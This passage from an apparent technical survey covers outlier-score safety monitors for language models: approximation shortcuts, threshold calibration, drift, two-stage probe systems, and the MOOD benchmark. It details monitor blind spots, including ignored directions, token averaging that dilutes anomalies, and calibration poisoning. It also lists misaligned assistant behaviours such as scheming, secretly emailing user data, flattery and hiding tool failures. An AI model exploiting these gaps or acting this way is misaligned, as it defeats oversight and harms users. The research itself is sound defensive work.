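This holds regardless of how much of the variance those components explain. The shortcut can still help when examples are scarce. If the developer knows the components accurately but has to estimate their covariance from n examples, keeping m of the d components gives a correlation of √(m/d) × √(1 − m/n). With 5,000 examples, the correlation is 0.55 when keeping 2,500 of the 4,096 components and 0.43 when keeping them all.

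**No correlations.** The diagonal shortcut divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation and adds up the squares. The weights are then the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, whose entries are the correlations rᵢⱼ between coordinates. The eigenvalues average 1, and their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries, hence

ρ = √( d / Σ rᵢⱼ² )

The sum includes d diagonal entries, each equal to 1. It also includes almost 17 million off-diagonal entries, so even weak correlations add up. If the typical (root mean square) correlation between two coordinates is 0.1, ρ is only 0.15.

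| Shortcut, d = 4,096 | Correlation with the exact squared distance | Multiplications per output |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples | 0.43 | 17 million |
| 85,000 examples | 0.98 | 17 million |
| 256 components | 0.25 | 1 million |
| 2,048 components | 0.71 | 8 million |
| Diagonal, typical correlation 0.1 | 0.15 | 8,000 |
| Diagonal, typical correlation 0.01 | 0.84 | 8,000 |

The diagonal shortcut needs very few examples, since it estimates only two numbers per coordinate. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, 200 examples give a correlation of about 0.99 with the exact Mahalanobis distance. But 200 examples are too few to show whether the coordinates are uncorrelated, because chance alone produces a typical sample correlation of 0.07 between unrelated coordinates. A developer has to subtract this noise before using the formula.

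Min and colleagues combine a diagonal distance with a full one. For each layer, they compute the diagonal distance between the change in activations from that layer to the next and the average change. This gives 28 to 48 numbers, depending on the model. They then compute a Mahalanobis distance on those numbers, using all the correlations between them. For a model with 32 layers of 4,096 coordinates, the whole score takes roughly 260,000 multiplications, compared with over 500 million for a full covariance matrix at every layer. The monitor slowed the model by less than 0.1%, but it flagged 12% to 16% of clean inputs in the backdoor tests.

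### What happens to outliers

The correlations above describe only ordinary outputs. Detecting an outlier depends on how far its score rises above ordinary scores, measured in units of their spread.

Estimating the covariance from too few examples makes all outliers harder to detect. If it is estimated from 5,000 examples, an outlier has to deviate about 1.5 times as far to stand out as much as it would with the true covariance.

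With only the leading 256 principal components, how much an outlier stands out depends on the direction in which it deviates. If it deviates within those components, it stands out four times as much as under the exact score, because the other 3,840 components no longer add noise. The shortened score can't detect outliers that deviate only in discarded components, however extreme they are. For example, it misses the outlier from the section on random projection, which deviates by 5 in the 1,000th principal direction and has an exact Mahalanobis distance of 171, compared with 64 for ordinary points.

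A monitor can detect this outlier with little extra computation by also recording the squared length of the part of the activation that the 256 components leave out. In the example, this squared length averages 2.8 for ordinary points, with a standard deviation of 0.09, and the outlier adds 25 to it.

The diagonal shortcut misses outliers whose coordinates are unusual mainly because they violate a correlation. Suppose two of the 4,096 coordinates have a correlation of 0.9, and an output is 6 standard deviations above the mean on one and 6 below on the other. This adds about 720 to the exact squared distance, or eight standard deviations of ordinary scores, but only 72 to the diagonal score, which is less than one standard deviation.

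Developers rarely know in advance which directions matter for detection. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, split the Mahalanobis distance of image embeddings into contributions from each principal direction and removed the directions step by step. Some models came close to their best detection with only a few high-variance directions, while others needed most of the directions. One vision transformer did best with mainly the low-variance directions, which developers discard if they keep only the leading components. Min and colleagues likewise argue that the clearest anomalies in language models occur in coordinates that hardly vary on clean inputs.

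### Shrinking the covariance

When there are fewer reference examples than dimensions, the sample covariance matrix S has no inverse. A common workaround is the pseudoinverse, which inverts S only in the directions in which the reference examples vary and gives all others a weight of zero. Sixty examples vary in at most 59 directions, so if the activations have 768 dimensions, the score ignores at least 709 directions.

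Shrinkage mixes the matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

Σ_α = (1 − α) S + α v I

Here v is the average variance over all directions, and α is between 0 and 1. The principal directions stay the same, but small variances rise and large ones fall. The mixed matrix always has an inverse, and a direction whose variance happens to be tiny in the sample no longer gets an enormous weight. Ridge regularisation, which adds a constant λ to every variance, puts the scores in the same order if λ/v = α/(1 − α).

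The cost is bias. Suppose the true variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the developer knows them exactly. Shrinkage with α = 0.1 then gives a correlation of 0.98 with the exact score. Relative to the spread of ordinary scores, an outlier in the 4,096th direction stands out 29% less and one in the first direction 41% more. With a limited sample the gain can be much larger than this loss, as random matrix theory shows for the same variances:

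| Reference examples | No shrinkage | Ledoit-Wolf | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 20,000 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 85,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The Ledoit-Wolf method chooses α from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the covariance matrix, not to preserve the order of the scores. The squared error depends mostly on the largest variances, but the distance gives the most weight to the smallest ones. In this example, the method sets α to about 0.01 for 5,000 examples, whereas a value of about 0.2 preserves the order best.

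Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured the effect on chatbot requests. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768-dimensional activations, on five or ten examples of each kind of request it should recognise. The score was the distance to the nearest class mean and had to flag requests of unknown kinds. The table gives the AUROC in percent:

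| Dataset | Reference examples | Pseudoinverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 classes | 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 |
| ROSTD, all classes | 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 96.1 | 95.7 | 96.1 |

Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage stayed within 0.1 points of the fixed α throughout. To check that the covariance caused the poor results, Talur and colleagues kept the model trained on five examples per class but computed the covariance from about 30,000 examples. On ROSTD, the AUROC rose from 85.0% to 98.9%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unknown requests, the false positive rate fell from 38% to 4%. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples.

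That is fewer examples than dimensions, and far fewer than are needed to rank ordinary points accurately. The CLINC150 result with 750 examples is similar. For Gaussian data in 768 dimensions, a score computed with the pseudoinverse from 750 examples has a correlation of only about 0.15 with the exact score, yet its AUROC on CLINC150 was within half a point of the result with shrinkage. The unknown requests were probably far enough from the known ones to stand out even though the score ranked the known ones in nearly random order. A monitor that has to find less obvious outliers would need a more accurate score.

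*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that shrinkage is also only a partial fix when a signal lies in high-variance directions, which the Mahalanobis distance weights least. The distance can fail even when the covariance is accurate. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, fitted the distance to only nine features with at least 200 examples and found that it ranked toxic inputs as less unusual than harmless ones.

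### Normalising the activations first

Real activations often vary more in length than a Gaussian distribution would predict. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found this in many image classifiers and traced poor detection to it. In one classifier, images with short activation vectors got low outlier scores even when they were outliers, so the detector missed them. They propose dividing every vector by its length, both when fitting the mean and covariance and when scoring.

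They tested 44 image classifiers on five sets of outliers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images. The average share of outliers missed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. For SwinV2-B, it fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. Three models did not benefit. Two of these had been trained with a recipe that already left the lengths behaving as a Gaussian distribution predicts, and their share of missed outliers rose by almost three percentage points.

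Normalisation changes accuracy but adds little computation, since finding a vector's length takes only 4,096 multiplications. But it also hides any outlier that differs from ordinary outputs only in length. In a Gaussian cloud centred on the origin with equal variance in every direction, all vectors get the same score after normalisation, including the vector of length 128 that almost every approximation in the earlier sections could detect. The method works on real classifiers because their activations form clusters away from the origin, so direction carries most of the information. Müller and Hein tested no language models, so a developer would have to check whether this is also true for conversations.

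Janiak and colleagues vary the degree of normalisation by dividing each vector by its length raised to a power β, where β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and β = 1 normalises it fully. The best β varied with the model and dataset. They choose it using only ordinary images, based on the number of directions in which the data vary locally and how quickly the variances fall off within a class. On image models, this usually did better than fixing β = 0 or β = 1.

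### One Gaussian without labels

Müller and Hein fit one mean per class, as do Talur and colleagues, but a developer's reference conversations usually have no classes. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) fit a single Gaussian with ridge regularisation to the token-averaged activations of all reference texts, without fine-tuning the language model. They tested the method on detecting unknown requests in CLINC150 and on telling film reviews (SST) from other texts.

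| Model and method | AUROC, CLINC150 | AUROC, SST |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, class means | 0.767 | 0.933 |
| BERT, best fine-tuned method | 0.821 | 0.981 |
| BERT, one Gaussian | 0.791 | 0.965 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one Gaussian | 0.856 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3-4B, one Gaussian | 0.903 | 0.951 |

On CLINC150, the single Gaussian improved steadily with newer and larger models and overtook fine-tuning. On SST, it did worse with Qwen3-4B than with the much older and smaller BERT. Barkley and colleagues also tested a more complex detector, a neural network with about 8 million parameters, trained on the same activations. With the smallest Qwen3 model, the network scored 0.764 on SST, far below the Gaussian. With Qwen3-4B, the two were almost equal on both tests. The network added 5.4 milliseconds per text and did not detect more than the Gaussian.

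This mainly reduces preparation work, because the developer needs no labels, fine-tuning or separate copy of the model, but the computation per output stays about the same. The effect on accuracy depends on the model and the task. Both tasks involve differences in topic or source that are present throughout the text.

### Reducing many tokens to one vector

Averaging over tokens can erase an anomaly before the score is computed. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens and two coordinates. Ordinary texts have tokens near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and unusual texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so no score based on the average can separate them.

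Averaging activations over a long text also dilutes a single unusual token. Suppose one token among 500 deviates by 100 standard deviations in one direction. The average shifts by 0.2, while the average of 500 independent tokens has a standard deviation of 0.045. In 4,096 dimensions, the shift adds only 20 to a squared distance that has a standard deviation of about 90 across ordinary texts. If the token were scored alone, its deviation would add 10,000 to the squared distance.

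AP-OOD, the method Hofmann and colleagues propose, learns which tokens to emphasise. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared differences along d directions. AP-OOD keeps this form but learns the directions, and it replaces the plain average along each direction w with a weighted one. Token zₛ gets a weight proportional to exp(β⟨zₛ, w⟩), so tokens that point along w count most. The method pools the reference set's tokens in the same way and takes the difference between the two results. With β = 0, all tokens count equally, and if there are also d directions, the score reduces to the Mahalanobis distance. Training needs only ordinary texts. It makes their distances small, and a penalty stops the directions from shrinking to zero.

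Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model that summarises BBC news articles. The score had to flag other kinds of input, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary articles. The table gives the share of unusual inputs that each method missed:

| Unusual input | Mahalanobis distance on the average | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 92.2% | 12.9% |
| Articles from many other newspapers | 64.0% | 5.8% |
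| Reddit posts | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Average | 39.7% | 4.7% |

The average hardly mattered for Reddit posts and chats, which differ from news throughout, but it failed on news from other publishers, which is much closer to the reference set. The best of the other methods, a trained detector called Deep SVDD, missed 27.8% of unusual inputs on average. The improvement was far smaller on a translation task, where AP-OOD still missed 70.4%, compared with 77.1% before.

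AP-OOD is more accurate but takes more computation. The developer has to train it, and the monitor has to process every token instead of one average. For a 500-token answer and 4,096 directions, this processing takes more than 8 billion multiplications. That is about 500 times as many as the Mahalanobis distance needs, but only 0.2% of the work of generating the answer. Using fewer directions reduces the computation proportionally.

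Using only the last token's activations takes no extra computation and can detect more failures than averaging over all tokens. In a language model that reads from left to right, only the last token's activations can draw on the whole conversation. Feng and colleagues compared three ways of reducing the tokens' activations to a single vector, using the Mahalanobis distance alongside a guard model (a classifier trained to label conversations safe or unsafe). With the guard model's own activations, the combination detected 44.8% of unfamiliar failures using the last token, 40.6% using the largest value of each coordinate, and 39.3% using the average. The guard model alone detected 38.8%, so adding the distance helped very little when the activations were averaged. With activations from the original model, before its training as a classifier, the combination detected between 39.3% and 40.0%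 under all three methods. Feng and colleagues attribute the last token's advantage partly to that training, which teaches the model to separate safe from unsafe conversations at the last token.

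## From a score to an alarm

If a developer sets the alarm threshold using harmless conversations scored in the same way as live traffic, the false positive rate stays close to the chosen value even when the score is a crude approximation. However, the monitor misses more unsafe outputs because of the approximation. Because unsafe outputs are rare, even a 1% false positive rate makes nearly every alarm false. Some developers therefore use a check that needs little compute to select a small share of the traffic, and run a more compute-intensive check only on that share.

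### Setting the threshold

Suppose a developer wants a false positive rate of 1% and has 999 harmless conversations that played no part in building the score. The developer scores them all and puts the threshold at the tenth-highest result. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express this kind of rule as a p-value. For a new output x and n calibration examples, the conformal p-value is

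p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm if p(x) is at most 0.01. With n = 999, it raises one when no more than nine calibration scores are at least as high as the new score. With fewer than 99 calibration scores, it can never raise an alarm, because the smallest possible p-value, 1/(n + 1), is above 0.01.

The rule assumes that the 999 calibration conversations and a new harmless one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. Ties can only lower this chance. This holds whether the score is the exact Mahalanobis distance, a random projection or even a random number, provided the monitor computes calibration and live scores by the same procedure. But a monitor that used random numbers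 would also flag only 1% of unsafe outputs.

Real approximations fall between these extremes. In the isotropic Gaussian cloud with 4,096 dimensions, the 1% threshold for the exact distance from the mean is about 65.7, so an output at distance 70 always raises an alarm. After a random projection to 256 dimensions and recalibration, the monitor still flags 1% of ordinary outputs, but it flags the output at distance 70 only about 40% of the time.

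Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, measured a similar trade-off between two signals for monitoring a small language model as it solved mathematics problems step by step. One signal came from a second model trained to check each step. The other came from the probabilities the first model had assigned to its own words, which took practically no computation to read. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, the second model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions and the probabilities caught about 50%.

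The 1% is an average over all possible calibration sets, and the rate for any particular set can be higher. With 999 examples, the actual false positive rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. With 9,999 examples, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. Bates and colleagues therefore also construct stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* uses a threshold with the same kind of guarantee and gives a minimum of 59 harmless examples for a false positive rate of 5%. The same formula gives 299 for a rate of 1%.

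A monitor that scores an answer several times has several chances to raise a false alarm. If it makes ten independent checks, each with a 5% false positive rate, the rate for the whole answer is about 40%. The developer can avoid this by calibrating the alarm threshold on the highest score in each harmless conversation, so that a 1% false positive rate applies to conversations rather than to single scores.

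### When the calibration stops working

The most avoidable error is setting the threshold on exact scores and then running the monitor on approximate ones. In the isotropic cloud, a graph search that misses half of the neighbours at random raises the k-nearest-neighbour scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a threshold that flags 1% of the exact scores would flag about 2% of the approximate ones. Projection to 256 dimensions preserves the average squared length but spreads the values much more widely, and the same mistake would raise the false positive rate from 1% to about 27%. Sampling directions lowers the scores instead. The best of 100,000 directions gives only about 7% of a point's exact outlyingness, so the exact threshold would practically never raise an alarm.

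Rebuilding an index can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. A new build of a search graph may miss different neighbours, a new random projection changes every score, and a larger reference set brings the nearest examples closer, which lowers the scores. Rescoring the stored calibration conversations with the new index and resetting the threshold corrects this.

A threshold can become badly wrong when the model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to flag harmful prompts, set each threshold for a 1% false positive rate, and then replaced the underlying language model. When the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. After another update, false alarms nearly stopped, but the share of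 harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it barely changes when the scores of harmless and harmful prompts shift together.

Shire and Kim reset the threshold using 1,000 stored harmless prompts in nine cases, and each time the false positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. With an outlier score, the developer also has to run the reference conversations through the new model after an update.

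The stored prompts also need protection. With 1,000 examples and a 1% target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so ten harmful prompts with very high scores can push it above the score of every harmless prompt. When Shire and Kim inserted ten such prompts, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. If unsafe outputs make up 0.01% of traffic, a random sample of 1,000 will usually contain none, so the main danger is that someone inserts harmful examples deliberately.

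### Drift in live traffic

The false positive rate can change as live traffic changes, even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose 1% of ordinary outputs are in a rare language and half of those exceed the threshold. They account for half of the monitor's 1% false positive rate. If the language's share of traffic grows to 5%, the overall rate rises to about 3%, although no output has become more dangerous. Even before the change, outputs in that language had a false positive rate of 50%, because the guarantee covers the average over all traffic, not each group.

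Developers can look for drift with a second monitor that compares recent scores with older ones, but that monitor needs calibration too. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested one that raises an alarm when the distribution of the last 100 classifier scores differs too much from a stored distribution. Its false alarm rate was 4.3% on the kind of harmless prompts used for calibration, but 23.4% on a mixture of harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations.

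Such a monitor also reacts only to fairly large changes. In a simulation by Leong, it reliably detected shifted scores only when they made up about 20% of the stream. Methods that accumulate small deviations over time could detect them at 4%, but needed more than 900 outputs to do so. Unsafe outputs at a rate of 100 per million are far below either level. A drift monitor can therefore show that the threshold needs recalibrating, but it cannot replace the alarm on individual outputs.

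In principle, a developer can correct for drift without collecting new harmless examples, by giving more weight to the calibration examples that resemble current traffic. This is difficult because embeddings have many dimensions. Leong estimated the weights with a simple classifier trained to distinguish old embeddings from new ones. For three of the four safety classifiers tested, this simple classifier separated the two groups perfectly, so every calibration example got the same minimum weight and the correction had almost no effect.

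The correction worked much better when the embeddings were first reduced to 32 principal components. For Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, the corrected prediction included the true label in 88.5% of cases, up from 55.5% and close to the 90% target. But the calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the test combined drift with a change in what the classifier had to detect.

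New calibration data are the more dependable remedy. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) calibrated a new model on fresh data after a swap and kept one drift alarm running throughout. In its monitoring experiments, the alarm went off within 5,000 queries in all 210 streams with a harmful shift, and in none of the 240 others. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) addresses drift whose direction is unknown in advance, using monitors that learn what kind of change to look for as data arrive. On three real datasets, one of them from a deployed AI system that writes clinical notes, these monitors detected shifts faster than fixed monitors at the same level of false alarms.

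### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, 100 of them unsafe. The monitor has a false positive rate of 1% and a detection recall of 45%, about what Feng and colleagues' combined monitor reached on unfamiliar failures.

| | Outputs | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 100 | 45% | 45 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 1% | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 10,044 |

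Only 45 of the 10,044 alarms are correct, or about 0.45%. At two minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 335 hours a day to find those 45 outputs, and they would still miss the other 55 unsafe ones. Even catching all 100 unsafe outputs would raise the share of correct alarms to only about 1%. For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.0045%, or about one in 22,000 harmless outputs.

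A developer can also directly control the share of flagged outputs that are false alarms. For a target share q, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of N outputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most qk/N, and flags the k outputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that with conformal p-values this keeps the expected share at or below q, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

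The requirements are strict when unsafe outputs are rare. To flag 50 of a million outputs with q = 10%, the procedure needs 50 p-values of at most 0.000005. A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples, so n must be at least 199,999. The unsafe outputs would also have to score higher than all but about one in 200,000 harmless ones.

### A good ranking can still give poor alarms

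Papers on monitoring usually report AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses a single strict one. If the scores of harmless and unsafe outputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about 75% of unsafe outputs at a 5% false positive rate, 50% at 1%, and only 22% at 0.1%.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* measured this gap in four settings. Its monitors were probes trained on activations, and it set each threshold using separate harmless examples, with 95% confidence that the false positive rate would stay within the target. In the first setting, the monitor identified high-stakes requests from users. In the second, it predicted, before the model had written anything, whether the model would refuse a request.

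The other two settings involved agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In AgentDojo, a test environment, an attacker hides an instruction in the result of a tool call, and the monitor predicted whether the agent would follow it. In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicted whether an agent operating a web browser would fail its task. The table shows the probes that used only activations.

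| Setting | AUROC | Detected at 5% target | Detected at 10% target | Actual false positive rate at 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.945 | 50.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
| Refusals | 0.934 | 71.9% | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| AgentDojo | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | – |

The four monitors fell short for different reasons. With only 69 harmless calibration examples, the first had to set its threshold at their highest score to be 95% sure of flagging fewer than 5% of harmless requests. That threshold flagged only 1% of harmless test requests and reduced detection. Adding text features raised the monitor's AUROC to 0.957 and its recall to 64.2% and 74.2% at the two targets. The refusal monitor had 372 calibration examples, so its missed detections at the 5% target came mainly from overlap between the scores of harmless and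 positive cases.

In AgentDojo, the calibration and test data did not match. The false positive rate was almost twice the target, which would have a probability of only 0.17% if the two sets were exchangeable. A variant that averaged activations over all tokens had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% target it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the hidden instruction. Each of these cases covered ten attempts at the same task, and a false alarm in any safe attempt counted against the monitor.

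The browser setting had only 23 independent harmless calibration examples. A 10% target requires 29, so the monitor could not set a threshold and raised no alarms, true or false.

The monitor with the highest AUROC can be the wrong choice. In an exploratory experiment on refusals, training a probe for low false positive rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its recall at the 10% target from 77.8% to 81.1%. At the 5% target, however, the same approach lowered recall from 71.9% to 57.4%. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) found a similar mismatch for alarms that must come before a failure begins. Even alarms raised at random had an AUROC of about 0.9, and ranking monitors by AUROC would not have identified the ones that warned in time.

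### Re-scoring what a cheap score selects

Two-stage monitoring gives every output a score that takes little compute, then forwards the highest-scoring few percent to a second stage. The second stage can compute the exact version of the same score or use a stronger model to read the text. If the first stage forwards 5% of outputs, the second does a twentieth of the work it would do on all traffic.

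When the second stage is the exact score, the first stage can be judged by how many of the outputs with the highest exact scores it passes on. Each entry in the table is the share of the top 1% by exact score that the first stage passes on, for jointly Gaussian scores.

| Correlation between cheap and exact score | 1% passed on | 5% passed on | 10% passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 85% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
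| 0.9 | 54% | 93% | 99% |
| 0.7 | 27% | 61% | 78% |

A monitor can make up for most of the error of a good approximate score by passing on more outputs to an exact scan than the final alarm needs. When the approximate and exact scores have a correlation of 0.9, the approximate score's top 10% includes nearly all of the exact top 1%. In the isotropic cloud, a score based on 1,000 sampled reference examples had a correlation of about 0.97 with the full scan. A monitor that used this score to select 5% of outputs for an exact scan would keep more than 99% of the exact top 1% and do about a twentieth of the computation.

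This does not make up for a very poor approximation. Projecting the isotropic cloud to 256 dimensions gives a correlation of 0.25, and passing on 10% of outputs then keeps only about 26% of the outputs in the exact top 1%.

An output raises an alarm only if it passes both stages, so the monitor's recall can't exceed the first stage's. The Gaussian table also assumes that errors occur at random, but some approximations miss the same kind of output every time. For example, the Mahalanobis distance on 256 principal components gives an ordinary score to an output that deviates only along the 1,000th principal component. A second stage that uses the exact distance would flag this output, but if the first stage passes on 10% of traffic, the output has only about a 10% chance of reaching the second.

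Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on cyberattack requests hidden in very long ones. A simple linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks. The missed attacks would never have reached the stronger model in a two-stage monitor that accepts every low-scoring prompt. The probe they selected instead bases its score on the most suspicious short stretch of text, and it missed 3%.

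Two stages can also reduce false alarms. In the example with 1,000,000 outputs, suppose the first stage sends 5% of harmless outputs and 80 of the 100 unsafe ones to the second. The second stage would flag 1% of harmless outputs and 90% of unsafe ones if it ran on every output. If the stages make independent errors, the result is 72 hits and about 500 false alarms, so 13% of alarms are for unsafe outputs. But if the harmless outputs that the second stage would flag all score high enough in the first stage to reach it, about 10,000 false alarms remain.

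The second stage therefore helps most when it uses different information from the first. *Activation Monitoring*, an early comparison of probes with classifiers that read text, found that the two methods' errors were uncorrelated. Computing the same outlier score exactly corrects approximation errors but adds little evidence about harm, because the exact and approximate scores are usually high for the same unusual but harmless texts.

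Calibration is simpler in this design. If the second stage uses the exact score and its threshold, the false positive rate cannot exceed that of the exact score alone, because the first stage can only remove alarms. The developer can also calibrate both stages together by running harmless conversations through the whole monitor.

### Two-stage monitoring at AI developers

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes itself as the first work to use activation probes as a first stage before a language model monitor. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since published measurements of such systems.

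Anthropic's system screens for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version in which a small language model screened every conversation and passed about 10% to a model roughly three times its size. The small model accounted for 77% of the total cost because it ran on every conversation. The later version replaces the small model with a linear probe on the deployed model's activations. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier screens the conversation, and the system combines both scores.

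Cunningham and colleagues ran the later version on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Out of a million queries, about 55,000 would reach the second stage and 500 would be flagged, compared with about 10,000 false alarms in the base-rate example. The system used about 40 times less compute than an earlier classifier that read every conversation. In tests with about 198,000 attempts to get past the system, attackers found one serious vulnerability. Live traffic has no labels for missed attacks, so the production figures show the system's compute use and flag rate but not the share of attacks it caught.

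Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a different rule for detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their monitor accepts prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using Flash on every prompt, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model made the results worse, because it misclassified some that the probe had classified correctly.

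Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds with the base rate in mind. They weighted errors on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. Both companies use trained probes as the first stage. An outlier score could take as little compute, but because it uses no examples of attacks, it would probably have to send more traffic to the next stage to catch as many known attacks.

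## Outlier scores beside a safety classifier

Many developers already run a guard model to label conversations safe or unsafe, and can add an outlier score to it. In the main test, adding the score raised average recall from 38.8% to 44.8%, with the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The score helped most with jailbreaks and scheming, but the monitor still missed nearly all insecure code, and it flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. A second study reports much better detection from an outlier score alone, but in most of its tests the harmful text also came from a different source than the safe text.

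### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues built MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to measure how well monitors detect failures that nobody foresaw. Existing guard models are unsuitable for such a test, because their training data cover so many kinds of harm that a truly unfamiliar one is hard to find. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on a deliberately restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure that it leaves out:

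- **Jailbreaks:** the user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it or presenting it as fiction.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant misuses a tool or hides a tool's failure. In one case, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant secretly does something extra. In one case, it emails the user's data to someone before checking whether 17 is a prime number.
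- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes a program with a security hole.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without being noticed.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user lavishly, sometimes while giving bad advice.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly steers the user towards self-damaging behaviour.

To check that these failures were unfamiliar to the guard model, Feng and colleagues had a language model search for conversations matching a description of each failure. It found matches in 93% to 100% of each test set but in at most 7.8% of the guard model's training data, and most of the matches in the training data were the language model's errors. The test conversations overlapped with the training data in length and reading difficulty, so a monitor could not detect the failures from those features alone.

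### Adding the two scores

Feng and colleagues tested four ways to detect unfamiliar conversations. The first takes the highest score from five guard models, in the hope that their scores will differ on unfamiliar text. The second is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. The third is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations from those of safe training conversations. The fourth prompts a language model for its certainty that the conversation follows a written set of rules.

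They combined the guard model with each of the last three by adding the scores:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ × S_outlier(x)

Without the weight λ, the Mahalanobis distances would outweigh the guard model's much smaller numbers. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation at a 1% false positive rate. They used none of the seven unfamiliar kinds to choose it, because a developer would have no examples of an unforeseen failure.

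The table gives the detection recall for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
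| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, which the guard model already detects well. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, recall is 31.3% for the guard model, 38.1% with the Mahalanobis distance and 39.2% with both scores.

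The Mahalanobis distance raised recall on jailbreaks by 18 percentage points and on scheming by 11. On insecure code, recall was only 1.8%, barely above the 1% expected from flagging conversations at random. The other two methods helped less. The five guard models gave nearly identical scores, and their combined recall averaged 37.1%, lower than that of a single guard model. Adding the language model's stated uncertainty gave 41.2%.

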